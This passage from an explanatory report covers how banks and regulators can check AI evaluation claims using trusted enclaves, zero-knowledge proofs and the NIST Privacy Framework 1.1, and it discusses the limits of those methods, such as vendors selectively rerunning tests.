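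The pilot still required considerable trust in Google, which supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the signed report. AVERI accepted this arrangement even though some of Google's code was proprietary and AVERI could not inspect all of it. A bank would face a similar choice with a vendor that keeps its software secret.

Anyone who uses an enclave must also trust the chip's manufacturer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. An enclave in a well-guarded data centre therefore offers better protection than one on a machine in the vendor's office.

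### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The vendor publishes a hash of its model, runs the test and computes a proof that this exact model produced the stated results. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. If the bank later doubts that the vendor still uses the tested version, it can ask for a proof of a single decision and compare the hashes.

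South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) tried this on models of different sizes in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A proof for one prediction took 0.1 seconds for a regression model with about 30 parameters and 2.9 seconds for a small random forest, which combines many decision trees. At those speeds, a test on 1,000 borrowers would take between 2 and 50 minutes. The method is therefore practical for a simple credit-scoring tool, but many real tools are larger and would take longer.

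Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. For one with only 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, though checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need more than four years to prove 500 answers of 100 tokens each.

Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. Proving 500 multiple-choice answers, with one run each, would take about 54 hours. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, but it reveals the values along a path through the model, including some of the model's weights. Because it reveals only those values, a single check could presumably miss tampering elsewhere.

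Checking can also take time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer. Checking a small 12-layer model took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds when the computer checked 12 parts at once.

The basic proofs from South and colleagues hide the model but reveal the test inputs, which would be unacceptable for loan applications. The vendor can hide the inputs too, but outsiders then learn only that the tool was correct on 95% of a secret set of records, without knowing whether the records describe real people. A trusted party would have to examine the records first and publish a hash of them.

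### What a valid proof leaves open

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular result, which makes it much harder to invent a figure or replace the model after the test. They cannot show that the provider considered the right risks, that the test measures those risks or that the test conditions resemble real use. South and colleagues acknowledge that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

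A vendor could publish a flawless proof of a test that covered only 100 self-employed applicants and 100 employees, too few to reliably detect a gap between error rates of 15% and 10%. A proof of overall accuracy could hide the same gap no matter how many applicants the vendor tested.

A vendor could also repeat the test on new samples until its tool passes, then publish the proof of that attempt alone. A bad tool with a 20% chance of passing on any one sample has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To prevent this, an independent evaluator should choose the data, and the vendor should commit to the data's hash and a pass mark before the test. Schnabl and colleagues propose a system that puts the enclave's results in a public register, which helps only if failed attempts appear there too.

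The AI Act gives such proofs no special status. A vendor can add one to its technical documentation, and a careful buyer may value it. An authority can still ask for the test data and documentation, and it should, because the weaknesses of a test are usually visible only there.

### The NIST Privacy Framework

A bank that adopted all these methods separately could easily overlook a copy of the log on an old server. The NIST Privacy Framework, a voluntary companion to the agency's frameworks for AI and cybersecurity, can help the bank organise them. NIST (2026) released the final version 1.1 on 8 December. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*, describes its five functions, which for safety evidence might look like this:

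| Function | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Identify | Lists every log, test set and copy, with its holder and purpose |
| Govern | Names the people responsible, sets retention periods and writes the limits into evaluators' contracts |
| Control | Shortens logs, deletes on schedule, and uses pseudonyms, synthetic data or noise |
| Communicate | Tells applicants how it uses their data and informs evaluators when it erases a record |
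| Protect | Restricts access and encrypts data, including inside an enclave during a test |

The 2025 draft already covered most of these measures. It called for data minimisation in log records and mentioned de-identification, privacy-preserving cryptography and the protection of data in use.

The bank then describes its current practice and its target in two profiles. The current profile might show seven organisations holding the full log with no deletion dates. The target profile might show two organisations holding the log and five using summaries or on-site access. The differences give the bank a list of changes to make. According to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*, NIST is still preparing implementation guidance.

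A bank can use the profiles to record why it kept some data and deleted the rest. This is more useful than declaring that it complies with the framework, which cannot satisfy a regulator. In the draft, NIST discouraged the idea of "compliance" with the framework because each organisation selects its own outcomes.

NIST also warned that privacy measures can conflict. If the bank encrypts or scatters data so thoroughly that its own staff cannot retrieve them, it may be unable to give an applicant a copy of her records. An applicant who suspects discrimination would then lose evidence she needs. Before adopting such a design, the bank should test whether it can still find and decrypt one person's log entry.
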